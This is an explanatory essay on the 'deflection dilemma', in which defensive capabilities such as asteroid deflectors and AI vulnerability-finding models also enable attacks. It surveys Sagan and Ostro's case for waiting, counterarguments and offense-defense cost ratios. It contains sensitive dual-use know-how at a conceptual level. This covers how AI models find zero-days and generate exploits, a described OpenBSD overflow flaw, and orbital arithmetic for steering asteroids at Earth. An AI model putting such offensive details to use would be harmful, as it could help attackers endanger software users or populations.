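# The deflection dilemma and AI defenses that can also be used to attack

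## What the deflection dilemma is and why it is asked of AI

The deflection dilemma is the problem that a capability built to prevent a catastrophe can also cause one. The name comes from planetary defense. A system that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can, with a suitable target and some extra effort, push a harmless asteroid onto one. The planetary scientists Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that building such a system too early would create more danger than it removed. Nobody had moved an asteroid at the time. NASA did so on September 26, 2022, when its DART spacecraft, weighing about 600 kilograms, struck the small asteroid Dimorphos. The impact shortened its twelve-hour orbit around a larger companion by 32 minutes, as the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf recounts in Nautilus' *Should We Really Be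 Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*

The same dilemma now arises in software security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds security flaws with almost no human help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. If it finds one, it writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration of the attack. The program's maintainers need that demonstration to confirm that the flaw is real and to test a fix, but an attacker could use the same report without changing it.

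One of the flaws sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but didn't check the start. A sender who placed the start about two billion positions from where it belonged could make the arithmetic overflow and crash the machine. One repair is to check the start as well, and anyone who understands why that works also knows how to crash a machine that lacks the repair. Anthropic reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it.

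A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee that an attacker can build an exploit. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. A patch is the maker's fix, and it protects only the users who install it. The patch gap is the time from the publication of a fix or disclosure until users install the fix. During that gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

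Finding a serious software flaw with AI doesn't always take much skill or money. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models in November 2026 to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for building websites, that ran on more than 40,000 sites. It took him six hours, and he reported the flaw. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and its competitor OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, because anyone who has a method for breaking a cipher can use it. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the remedy is to switch to different cryptography, and neither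 company expects to finish switching its own systems until the first half of 2027.

### Three problems under one name

Dual-use technology can be used for both protection and harm, and most AI fits that description. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) call advanced AI systems inherently dual-use, with some exceptions. They give the example of pattern recognition, which can detect an intruder on a network or help the intruder avoid detection. The term is too broad to settle much, and people apply it to three problems that need different remedies.

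The most familiar case is a tool that someone can misuse. For example, a model that writes fluent email can also write fraudulent email. Its ordinary work produces nothing dangerous, and it causes harm only when a user wants it to. The natural remedies are therefore to limit who can use the model and which requests it fulfills.

A defense whose construction also produces a means of attack is a harder problem, because the danger remains even when the builders have good intentions. Trustworthy engineers who build an asteroid deflector have still built a machine for moving asteroids, and a researcher who confirms a zero-day in order to report it has an exploit. A thief, a leak, a careless operator or a later government could then put either to harmful use. Screening the builders therefore helps only so far, and the main decisions become whether to build the defense, when, and how long to keep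 it secret. This is the deflection dilemma in the strict sense. Whether it arises depends on separability, meaning whether defenders can build and use a protection without also producing the means of attack.

Other defenses provoke rivals. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed situations in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy large enough for that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to. Even fortresses can alarm the neighbors, because they can free an army to invade elsewhere. Jervis cites Churchill's report that in 1936 the German foreign minister looked forward to finishing Germany's western fortifications, since France would then be unable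 to come to the aid of central Europe. The remedy is to reassure rivals, which depends on what they can observe.

One project can raise all three problems. Sagan and Ostro worried about deliberate misuse of asteroid deflection, and they also expected any nation that acquired it to cause anxiety worldwide. A policy that solves one problem may not solve the others. For example, vetting every user of a flaw-finding model does not stop attackers from using a stolen folder of exploits.

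### The balance as a ratio of costs

Whether a capability with two uses does more good than harm depends partly on which use is cheaper. The offense-defense balance is the cost of a given attack compared with the cost of defending against it, for particular actors and aims. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as a ratio between what an attacker needs in order to take territory and what the defender has deployed. In symbols,

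$$B = \frac{C_A}{C_D}$$

where $C_D$ is what the defender has spent and $C_A$ is the least an attacker must spend to succeed anyway. If $B$ is above 1, defense has the advantage. If it is below 1, offense does.

Jervis reports that after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, an anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000. If stopping one tank takes five missiles, the defender spends $100,000 to offset $500,000, and the ratio is 5. If it takes fifty missiles, the defender spends $1 million and the ratio falls to 0.5. The break-even point is 25 missiles per tank, but how well a missile would perform in the next battle was harder to establish than its price. Some analysts concluded from the war that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, but Jervis thought that no firm judgment was possible after closer study.

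The same difficulty arises in software. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others. An attacker with the same model would pay about the same for the search, so the ratio depends mostly on what each side must do next. The defender must write a patch and install it on every machine that matters, while the attacker needs a working exploit and one unpatched machine worth attacking. The ratio also depends on the attacker's aim. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash computers, which is useful for extortion or disruption but much less useful for stealing files.

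### Jervis's two variables

Jervis wanted to know when a state can become safer without making others less safe, and he singled out two variables. One is the balance between offense and defense. His version of the cost test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. This bears mainly on arms races. He treated separately the question of whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has, which affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

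His other variable is distinguishability: whether an observer can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. Combining the two gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous | States still alarm one another, but their security needs may be compatible |
| Observers can tell the postures apart | No security dilemma; aggression is possible, with some warning | Doubly stable |

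Jervis thought an advantage for defense would soften the security dilemma, but a clear difference between defensive and offensive forces would nearly abolish it. A state that owns only forts and fixed guns cannot invade, so its neighbors can leave it alone. If it starts buying heavy mobile artillery, they have warning. States can also sign a treaty that bans such artillery but permits forts. None of this works when attack and defense use the same equipment. Peaceful and aggressive states then buy the same things, so their neighbors cannot infer their intentions from the purchases, and a ban disarms defenders along with attackers. The deflection dilemma is therefore most severe where nobody can tell the two uses apart.

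People already disagreed between the world wars about how often that happens. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis conceded that no clean definition exists, but he thought comparisons were often possible. Fortifications and systems that warn of an attack are almost purely defensive, while weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always offensive. The closest biological counterpart to a warning system is probably biosurveillance, which means monitoring people, animals, wastewater or other samples for signs of dangerous pathogens.

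A stockpiled zero-day exploit looks offensive by that last test, since much of its value depends on the software's maker not knowing about the flaw. The search that produces it is much harder to classify, because a defender and an attacker can run the same model on the same code with the same instructions. They act differently only afterward, when the defender reports the result. For a while, the difference between finding flaws and exploiting them was useful. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The researchers attribute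 the change to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

A defense can be separable from attack without being distinguishable from it. For example, a company might use a model to find flaws, patch them and destroy every exploit it made along the way. No weapon would remain, but outsiders would have only the company's word for that. Jervis's framework also applies imperfectly to AI, because he was writing about states that could watch one another's shipyards and railways, and an exploit is a file, which is harder to observe. The people who might use an exploit include criminals and lone individuals, who are not bound by treaties and do not need to match anyone's arms budget.

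### Four positions and where they part

Sagan and Ostro proposed leaving the dangerous capability unbuilt until a specific threat appears. The asteroid case is itself disputed. In *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the same dual-use logic, known during the Cold War as "Ivan's Hammer", but argues that the alarm is unwarranted.

Others would build defenses first, on the principle of differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues emphasize relative timing and use the preference given to low-emission technologies as their model. They think the approach may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom articulated the idea,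 and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a related program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favors defensive and preferably decentralized technologies. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites an old precedent in the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of how to defend cities.

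Another approach is to accept that a dual-use capability will exist and give defenders earlier or fuller access to it than others get. This is called differential access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By October 2026, Anthropic had replaced this small group with three tiers of access that security teams apply for.

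The fourth position is that there is no single offense-defense balance. Corsi and colleagues observe that the same AI system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another, depending on how people develop, deploy and control it. People who hold this view rely on institutions: rules for disclosing flaws, organizations that install patches promptly, and someone with the authority to act when those organizations don't.

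Much of the disagreement is about time. Waiting is attractive for asteroids because a good survey would probably give decades of warning. But Anthropic expects models with Mythos Preview's abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who will not use them safely. If that is right, defenders who wait may face attackers who already have these abilities. Advocates of building defenses first have to say which defenses can be developed without also developing an attack, since speeding up the others speeds up attacks too. Differential access works only while the chosen defenders keep their lead. They could lose it if the model is stolen or if someone releases a comparable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

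Researchers also disagree about where the competition ends up. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to describe offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Carlini and colleagues expect something similar for AI and software, with defenders eventually ahead after a period that may be tumultuous. The length of that period depends on how many flaws remain to be found and how quickly fixes reach users. The answer for software may not apply to biology, because the human body can't be patched the way software can.

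## The case for waiting: Sagan and Ostro on asteroid deflection

### From a Soviet weapon to a side effect of defense

The idea of using an asteroid as a weapon predates Sagan's interest in it. Founders Pledge traces it to Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace engineer. In January 1962, Cole warned a meeting of the American Astronautical Society that the Soviet Union might be able to steer an asteroid into a target on Earth by 1970. He and Donald Cox discussed the danger again in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. A National Space Society tribute, also titled *Islands in Space*, highlights the book's ideas on exploring, mining and colonizing asteroids.

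Cole feared that a hostile state would build the weapon on purpose. According to Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), some members of the American weapons establishment had the same fear in the early 1980s, and there was talk of the United States learning the technique too. Sagan worried instead that a program everyone supported, for protecting Earth, would supply the weapon as a by-product. He compared this to the fate of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily. Its people blamed a marsh for disease and drained it against an oracle's advice, and the disease stopped. But the marsh had also kept their enemies out, and in 552 BC an army from Syracuse crossed the dry ground and killed them all.

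The program that worried Sagan was taking shape in January 1992, when the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory held a workshop on intercepting asteroids and comets. The proceedings, edited by Canavan, Solem and Rather (1993), cover ways to track, deflect and destroy these objects. Sagan and Ostro complained that nobody at the three-day workshop had clearly said the technology might be dangerous. Nuclear weapons were central to the plans because larger asteroids are harder to move. In *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, Ahrens and Harris (1992) found that a rocket-launched mass could divert an object about 100 meters across by hitting it, but that nuclear explosions seemed to be the only practical way to move larger ones.

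Sagan published his objection that year in "Between Enemies", an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to Nautilus, he reasoned that the odds of needing to divert an asteroid in any 50-year period were about 1 in 10,000, and that the odds of misuse were almost certainly higher. Sagan and Ostro (1994) developed the argument in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, a short article in Nature, and in a longer one in Issues in Science and Technology that summer. They also wrote a technical chapter, "The Deflection Dilemma", with Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos. Canavan, though, argued in *What Can We Do About It?* that the hazard justified spending $50 million to $100 million a year on detection and defense.

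The chapter appeared in a book that grew out of a 1993 conference, where Sagan and the physicist Edward Teller spoke in separate sessions. Morrison recalls in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that the two men, bitter opponents on nuclear policy, agreed that the hazard was real and that a survey of dangerous asteroids should come first. Teller also wanted to test nuclear defenses, while Sagan wanted to put them off.

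### Rare impacts, long warning and many harmless asteroids

Sagan and Ostro begin with how rarely a natural impact threatens civilization. They estimate that an asteroid has to be about 1.5 kilometers across to cause a global catastrophe. Such an impact would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture for a time and probably kill more than a billion people. One happens roughly every 500,000 years, so the odds for the coming century are about 1 in 5,000. If 1.5 billion people died each time, the average would be 3,000 deaths a year, compared with 3 million from smoking when they wrote. They accept that this average may understate how bad the end of civilization would be. But they reply that anyone who gives it special weight must also compare asteroids with other unlikely disasters of that size, such as pandemics.

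They then argue that there would be plenty of warning. The proposed Spaceguard survey would have used six telescopes to find more than 95 percent of asteroids at least a kilometer across, within 30 years and for $300 million. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so once astronomers have catalogued one, they can usually tell decades ahead whether it will hit Earth. With that much notice, a civilization would lose almost nothing by waiting to build a deflector until it found a threat, and by then it would probably have cheaper and safer technology.

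A deflector that already exists can be misused at any time. Sagan and Ostro concede that steering a harmless asteroid into Earth is harder than pushing a dangerous one away, but not by orders of magnitude (Founders Pledge thinks they underrate the difficulty of aiming). Their best candidate was 1991 OA, which is about a kilometer across and will pass within 4.5 million kilometers of Earth's orbit in 2070. With Harris and Canavan, they calculated that nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons, equivalent to three 20-megaton bombs, could steer it into Earth. Impact energy grows with the cube of the diameter, and a one-kilometer asteroid would release about 30,000 megatons, some 500 times the energy of those explosions. They knew of no other way for a few nuclear weapons to destroy civilization, although 1991 OA is smaller than their 1.5-kilometer threshold for a global catastrophe.

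An attacker would also need an asteroid in the right place. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometer across, and one of these would come close enough to use only about once a century. The full population was probably around 2,000, so a complete catalog would offer a suitable asteroid about once every five years. This fits their estimate that an attacker with such a catalog might need "no more than a few years" to choose an asteroid, move it and hit Earth. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan shortens this to perhaps a year.

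An asteroid that wrecks the climate also wrecks the attacker's country, so it is a poor weapon for winning a war. Sagan and Ostro worried about people who would not care, such as a tyrant facing defeat, a religious fanatic, or someone bent on revenge. They also feared careless technicians. Their main example is Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. Sagan admits that Hitler's subordinates did not carry out the order, and that a deflection mission would involve many people who could refuse. But he imagines a secretive state telling its engineers that the asteroid is about to hit Earth and that their job is to push it away. Most of them would be doing the same work as on a real rescue mission, so the two uses would be, in Jervis's terms, indistinguishable even to the crew.

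Outsiders might notice more, since many countries would be watching an asteroid like 1991 OA and a series of nuclear explosions is hard to hide. Sagan and Ostro doubted that this was enough, because states might not share their tracking data, few would pay to monitor explosions 300 million kilometers away, and an attacker might set off the bombs behind the asteroid. Nautilus also reports that current surveys look for new objects and do not recheck the roughly 30,000 already in the catalog. Sagan and Ostro considered reserving the technology for the United Nations, much as AI companies now reserve some models for chosen defenders, or spreading it among many nations so that each could check the others. They called both ideas wildly unrealistic, and a rival's deflector does little to deter someone who wants the catastrophe.

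Sagan still thought that a civilization that never learned to move asteroids would eventually die from one. He argued for waiting because misuse is a danger on short timescales and impacts are a danger on long ones. His article with Ostro and his book *Pale Blue Dot* differ slightly on when the waiting should end. In the article, work would start when astronomers find a threatening object. In the book, Sagan would wait until political institutions had made misuse much less likely, which he thought would take decades at least and probably centuries, and then practice on small asteroids. If astronomers found a threatening object before the institutions were ready, work would begin under the article's rule but not under the book's.

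### How far a small push reaches

The same physics makes early deflection easy and gives an attacker so many asteroids to choose from. A push along an asteroid's direction of travel matters mainly because it changes how long the asteroid takes to go around the Sun. Suppose the asteroid moves at speed $v$ on a nearly circular orbit that takes time $P$, and a push adds a small speed $\Delta v$. The extra energy moves it to an orbit that is larger by a fraction $2\Delta v/v$. By Kepler's third law the time for one orbit grows by one and a half times that fraction:

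$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta v}{v}$$

So speeding an asteroid up makes it late. After one orbit it is behind its old schedule by $\Delta P$, a time in which it would have covered a distance of $v\,\Delta P = 3\,\Delta v\,P$. The delay grows with every orbit, and after a total time $t$ the asteroid trails its old position by about

$$d \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

Canavan explains in Time's *Look Out* that a slight deflection grows with each orbit. Delaying the asteroid is enough to make it miss, because Earth moves by its own diameter in about seven minutes.

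NASA's DART test offers a check on the formula. The head-on collision slowed Dimorphos and shortened its orbital period by 32 minutes, or 4.4 percent. Its speed should therefore have changed by a third of that, about 1.5 percent. Dimorphos circles its companion so slowly that this is only a few millimeters per second. According to Stevenson, in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence*, the force of the collision alone should have changed the orbital period by about seven minutes, and the debris thrown off by the impact provided the rest of the push.

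Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers. With ten years' notice, the velocity change needed to move an asteroid that far is

$$\Delta v \approx \frac{6.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{m}}{3 \times 3.2 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s}} \approx 0.007\ \text{m/s}$$

That is less than one centimeter per second. An asteroid discovered late needs a much larger change in velocity. The factor of three builds up only over whole orbits, so over a few days the distance moved is roughly $\Delta v \times t$. Moving an asteroid by one Earth radius in three days therefore takes about 25 meters per second. Sagan and Ostro note that a single push of more than about 1 meter per second would break up the asteroid, so they would use a series of smaller explosions and track the orbit after each.

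A system that can change an asteroid's velocity by 1 meter per second can shift its position by about 950,000 kilometers, or roughly 150 Earth radii, over ten years. That is more than a hundred times stronger than a rescue with ten years' notice requires, and all the surplus is available for misuse. Harris, Canavan, Sagan and Ostro found that the number of opportunities for misuse depends almost entirely on the velocity change a system can produce. At about 1 meter per second, they counted roughly 100 such opportunities for each time Earth would need defending.

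Simple geometry gives a ratio of the same size. An asteroid whose path crosses Earth's will hit only if it reaches the crossing within about one Earth radius of the right position. An operator who can shift asteroids by 100 Earth radii along their paths can cause an impact with any that would have arrived up to 100 radii early or late, and there are about 100 times as many of those. A push of 1 meter per second moves an asteroid that far in a little under seven years.

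The magazine article's figures imply a much higher ratio of 100,000 to 1, with one usable asteroid every five years, or 20 a century, and a need to defend Earth once every 5,000 centuries. The difference is probably because the article assumes a stronger deflection system, since 1991 OA passes about 700 Earth radii from Earth's orbit.

A system that can change an asteroid's velocity by only 1 centimeter per second, used ten years ahead, can shift its path by only about one and a half Earth radii, so it offers few more chances for misuse than for defense. Harris and his co-authors thought it imprudent, in their time, to build a powerful system that could deflect an asteroid with only a few days' notice. A weak system is less worrying, unless its owner can use it repeatedly on the same asteroid. DART was weaker still. Changing the speed of a one-kilometer asteroid by 1 meter per second would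 take about 100,000 times the momentum that DART gave to Dimorphos, if the two bodies have similar densities.

### The break-even point

The opportunities show what an attacker could do, but the decision to build depends on how likely an attack is. Let $n$ be the annual chance of a natural catastrophe, $m$ the annual chance of misuse that the deflector adds, and $w$ the share of natural impacts that a civilization could still stop if it waited. Suppose for simplicity that a deflector built now would stop every natural impact and that both kinds of catastrophe do equal harm. Building now then reduces the total risk only if

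$$m < (1 - w)\,n$$

Odds of 1 in 5,000 per century make $n$ about 2 in a million per year. If waiting would stop no impacts, $w$ is zero, and a misuse risk of 2 in a million per year cancels the benefit of building now. If waiting would still stop 95 percent of impacts, building now helps only with the other 5 percent, and the break-even risk falls to 1 in 10 million per year. The table also gives the break-even point as a share of opportunities taken, using the ratio of 100 to 1.

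| Share of impacts that waiting would still stop | Misuse risk that cancels the benefit of building now | Equivalent share of misuse opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in a million per year | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 200 |
| 95% | 1 in 10 million per year | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 50 million per year | 1 in 10,000 |

Some of the inputs are uncertain. *Pale Blue Dot* puts civilization-threatening impacts at one every 200,000 years, which would multiply every annual threshold by 2.5. If a deliberate impact killed a tenth as many people as a natural one, the thresholds would rise tenfold. Neither change would justify building early if the true risk of misuse is anywhere near 1 in 10,000 per year.

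Nobody knows how likely a deflector is to be misused. Sagan and Ostro, citing history, call the probability "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. Sagan recalls that a year before the Chernobyl disaster, a Soviet deputy minister estimated that the plant would run for 100,000 years before a serious accident. NASA contractors were similarly confident about the space shuttle a year before Challenger exploded. If waiting would stop 95 percent of impacts, the builders of a deflector could justify going ahead now only if they were a hundred times more confident than the deputy minister, and right. The two accidents are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises such a low risk, but weaker evidence that the risk is high. Hitler and Stalin show that some rulers are willing to kill on an enormous scale, but not how often such a ruler will also control a space program,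 find a suitable asteroid and keep enough people obedient for long enough.

### Surveys and comets

Sagan and Ostro made an exception for finding and tracking asteroids. A survey is cheap, and it makes waiting safe, because without it the first sign of an asteroid might be the impact. Stevenson reports that by 2023 the search had found nothing with a real chance of hitting Earth in about the next century. Each large asteroid that astronomers catalog and rule out as a threat also lowers $n$, which reduces what an early deflector could achieve.

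Yet an attacker would also use the catalog to choose an asteroid. By Sagan and Ostro's figures, completing it would make suitable objects available twenty times as often. They accepted this because an attacker with a list of orbits would still need a deflector to move anything. They worried more about how the public would react to a survey. Within a generation it might chart 30,000 objects at least 100 meters across, and there would be thousands of near misses before astronomers found one about to hit. Frightened voters might then demand defenses against threats that did not exist. Sagan called surveillance a possible "booby trap" for this reason. As a remedy, he thought NASA should provide accurate orbits and educate the public.

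Long-period comets are the hardest case for waiting. They come from beyond the outermost planet with only a few months' warning, and their gas and dust hide the solid core that a deflector would have to push. Sagan and Ostro estimate that comets may account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, or about 1 in 20,000 per century. They still favor waiting, without claiming that a civilization could build a defense in time, because an adequate one was beyond the world's economic means and would bring even less acceptable risks of its own. They add that humanity would probably face many smaller asteroids first, and that distant detectors might one day provide earlier warning.

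Waiting means accepting the risk from comets for now, and the break-even calculation suggests that this was reasonable. If a system built today could also stop comets, waiting would stop 95 percent of the asteroids but none of the comets, or about 71 percent of all impacts, and the threshold would rise from 1 to about 6 in 10 million per year. The gain from stopping comets is small, and a system that works within months has to be powerful. Sagan describes one proposal to knock a comet off course by hitting it with a small asteroid, which would require steering an asteroid into a target, the skill he least wanted anyone to practice.

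### Four conditions

Without the astronomy, the case for waiting rests on four conditions:

1. The same capability serves for both protection and attack.
2. Opportunities for misuse outnumber the occasions for defense.
3. Waiting costs little.
4. The capability will not exist unless defenders build it.

Sagan did not think most dangerous technologies trap people this way. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, were a bad choice among several possible ones, and industry could replace them. He called such cases dilemmas of wisdom or timing. People can also avoid the trap wherever engineers can find a design that protects but cannot be used to attack. A deflector too weak to move an asteroid without decades of notice comes close to such a design. The expected number of attacks is the number of opportunities multiplied by the share that attackers take. If there are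 100 opportunities for every impact the defense would prevent, an attacker who takes one in a hundred cancels out a perfect defense, whereas at a ratio of 1 to 1 he would have to take every opportunity.

The case for waiting is especially strong for asteroids because waiting adds little risk. If $w$ falls from 95 percent to zero, the tolerable risk of misuse rises twentyfold. For asteroids, $w$ stays high because natural impacts are rare and asteroids do not respond to what people do. A human opponent, by contrast, can attack sooner on learning that the defenders have decided to wait.

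Sagan and Ostro do not list the last condition, and parts of their article count against it. They expected telescopes, precise spacecraft, heavy rockets and nuclear weapons to spread quickly, so many nations might soon be able to find and reach asteroids even without a planetary defense program. The $m$ in the inequality is only the risk that the defenders add. If others would acquire the means anyway, the defenders add less risk, perhaps only what comes from practical experience in pushing asteroids and measuring how they respond. A country that held back would still be exposed to an attack, and it would have no deflector to push the asteroid away.

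## The case that the asteroid danger is overstated

Sagan and Ostro counted the asteroids that an attacker could use, but a Founders Pledge report concludes that hardly anyone would want to use one. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours had written that deliberate deflection could pose the greatest threat to Earth from space this century. It revised that page in December 2024 to reflect the report's arguments.

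### A poor weapon for a state

As a weapon, an asteroid would destroy friends along with enemies, could be used only once and would take a long time to arrive. Founders Pledge calculates that even a very fast asteroid, moving at 240,000 miles per hour, would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The quarrel behind the attack might be over by the time the asteroid arrived. The attacker would also have to wait for a suitable asteroid, and astronomers in the target country would probably know about it too.

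In *Space Weapons*, a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, Preston, Johnson and colleagues (2002) considered using asteroids a few tens to a few hundred meters across as a substitute for nuclear weapons. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so about 3,600 times as many asteroids pass within that distance as hit Earth, and an attacker able to divert them might wait only a month or two for one. The main obstacle was cost. The attacker would need machinery to mine the asteroid and throw the rock off it, an effort the researchers compared to building a solar power station in orbit. In 1977, designers estimated that such a station would cost about $254 billion in 1999 dollars, compared with about $20 billion in 1996 dollars for the Manhattan Project. Because cheaper and faster weapons of mass destruction were available, the researchers expected asteroid weapons to remain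 science fiction.

Sagan and Ostro could have accepted most of this. They also thought an asteroid was useless for winning a war, and worried instead about defeated tyrants, fanatics and careless technicians. Preston and colleagues set aside asteroids more than a kilometer across, reasoning that nobody would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. But Sagan and Ostro had asteroids close to that size in mind, and someone who wanted to cause a mass extinction wouldn't need a credible threat.

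Founders Pledge argues that even such people would not need an asteroid, because anyone who can move a large one can kill on a huge scale more cheaply, for example with a contagious biological weapon. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) counted only five countries, plus the European Space Agency (ESA), that could launch interplanetary missions, and four of the five have nuclear weapons. These are good reasons not to expect a doomsday cult to build a deflector from scratch, but they are a weaker reply to Sagan and Ostro, who imagined that the defenders had already paid for one. A ruler who inherits a working deflector pays only to use it. He might still prefer a pathogen, so the objection is strongest if engineered pandemics are easy to start.

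### Pushing the asteroid back

Founders Pledge puts particular weight on the defender's chance to respond. Asteroids are slow, and if one country can push an asteroid toward Earth, another may be able to push it away again. That requires a second deflector outside the attacker's control and enough warning to use it. Suppose astronomers notice the new orbit three months before impact. Moving the asteroid by one Earth radius in that time takes a velocity change of roughly

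$$\Delta v \approx \frac{6.4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{m}}{7.9 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s}} \approx 0.8\ \text{m/s}$$

That is close to the 1 meter per second at which Sagan, Ostro and their co-authors counted 100 opportunities for misuse per defense. If the world relied on pushing asteroids back, several countries would therefore need to keep powerful deflectors ready, and each deflector could also be misused. Preston and colleagues add that even an advanced nation has little chance of diverting a large asteroid detected late in its approach. Founders Pledge concedes in a note that the attacker could also break the asteroid into pieces that stay on course.

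### Hitting Earth and hitting a country

Aiming an asteroid at a target is harder than deflecting one away from Earth, because an attacker has to send it to one particular place and a defender only has to make it miss. The space writer James Oberg and other advocates of planetary defense made this argument in reply to Sagan, according to Founders Pledge.

The difference is easy to put in numbers. Suppose an asteroid would pass a distance $D$ from the attacker's aim point, and the attacker can accept missing that point by $r$. The largest error the attacker can afford, as a share of the whole shift, is

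$$\varepsilon = \frac{r}{D}$$

Preston and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent error could move the impact point by about 1,000 kilometers, which implies a total shift of about 100,000 kilometers. The table applies the formula to that case and to Sagan and Ostro's example, the asteroid 1991 OA, which would have had to be moved by 4.5 million kilometers.

| What the attacker wants to hit | Acceptable miss | Allowed error, shift of 100,000 km | Allowed error, 1991 OA |
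|---|---|---|---|
| A particular site | 1 km | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| A large city | 10 km | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
| A country 1,000 km wide | 500 km | 1 in 200 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Anywhere on Earth | 6,400 km | 1 in 16 | 1 in 700 |

A defender has no such upper limit. If the asteroid is heading for the center of the Earth, moving it by one Earth radius is enough, and moving it five times as far is usually just as good.

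So the objection works much better against a state that wants to hit an enemy and spare itself than against someone who wants to hit Earth anywhere. An attacker can also correct the asteroid's course. If the first push on 1991 OA is off by 1 percent, the asteroid is still up to 7 Earth radii from its aim point. A second push with the same percentage error reduces that to less than a tenth of a radius. Sagan and Ostro already planned a series of explosions with tracking after each one. The attacker would need good measurements, spare bombs and explosions with predictable effects, but not the accuracy of a missile.

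The difficulty of aiming an asteroid is more reassuring for accidents. If technicians botch a push on an asteroid that was going to miss Earth, it will almost certainly still miss. Founders Pledge similarly argues that hackers who seized control of a deflection test might not be able to hit a small target with a system designed only to push an asteroid off its path. It is more concerned about hackers disabling a mission to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, since they wouldn't have to aim anything.

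### Unlikely, and perhaps still the larger risk

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Both can be true because natural impacts are so rare. By the earlier break-even calculation, if a civilization that waited could still stop 95 percent of impacts, a misuse risk of 1 in 10 million per year would cancel the benefit of building a deflector now. Founders Pledge thinks asteroid weapons are unlikely but does not say how unlikely. It recommends that donors fund general work on arms control rather than work on preventing asteroid weapons. That could be good advice even if the risk were 1 in a million per year, which is ten times too high to justify building the deflector now.

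Ord also suggests that crude methods of deflection, such as nuclear explosions, may be the best ones to pursue. They are strong enough to knock an asteroid off course but not precise enough to drop it on a chosen country. That would remove a motive for states at war, but it wouldn't stop someone who is content to hit Earth anywhere. Nuclear explosions are also the most powerful method, and more power gives an attacker more asteroids to choose from, so a method that is both imprecise and weak would be safer. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, cite a 2007 NASA report that rated explosions near an asteroid's surface 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear alternatives it analyzed.

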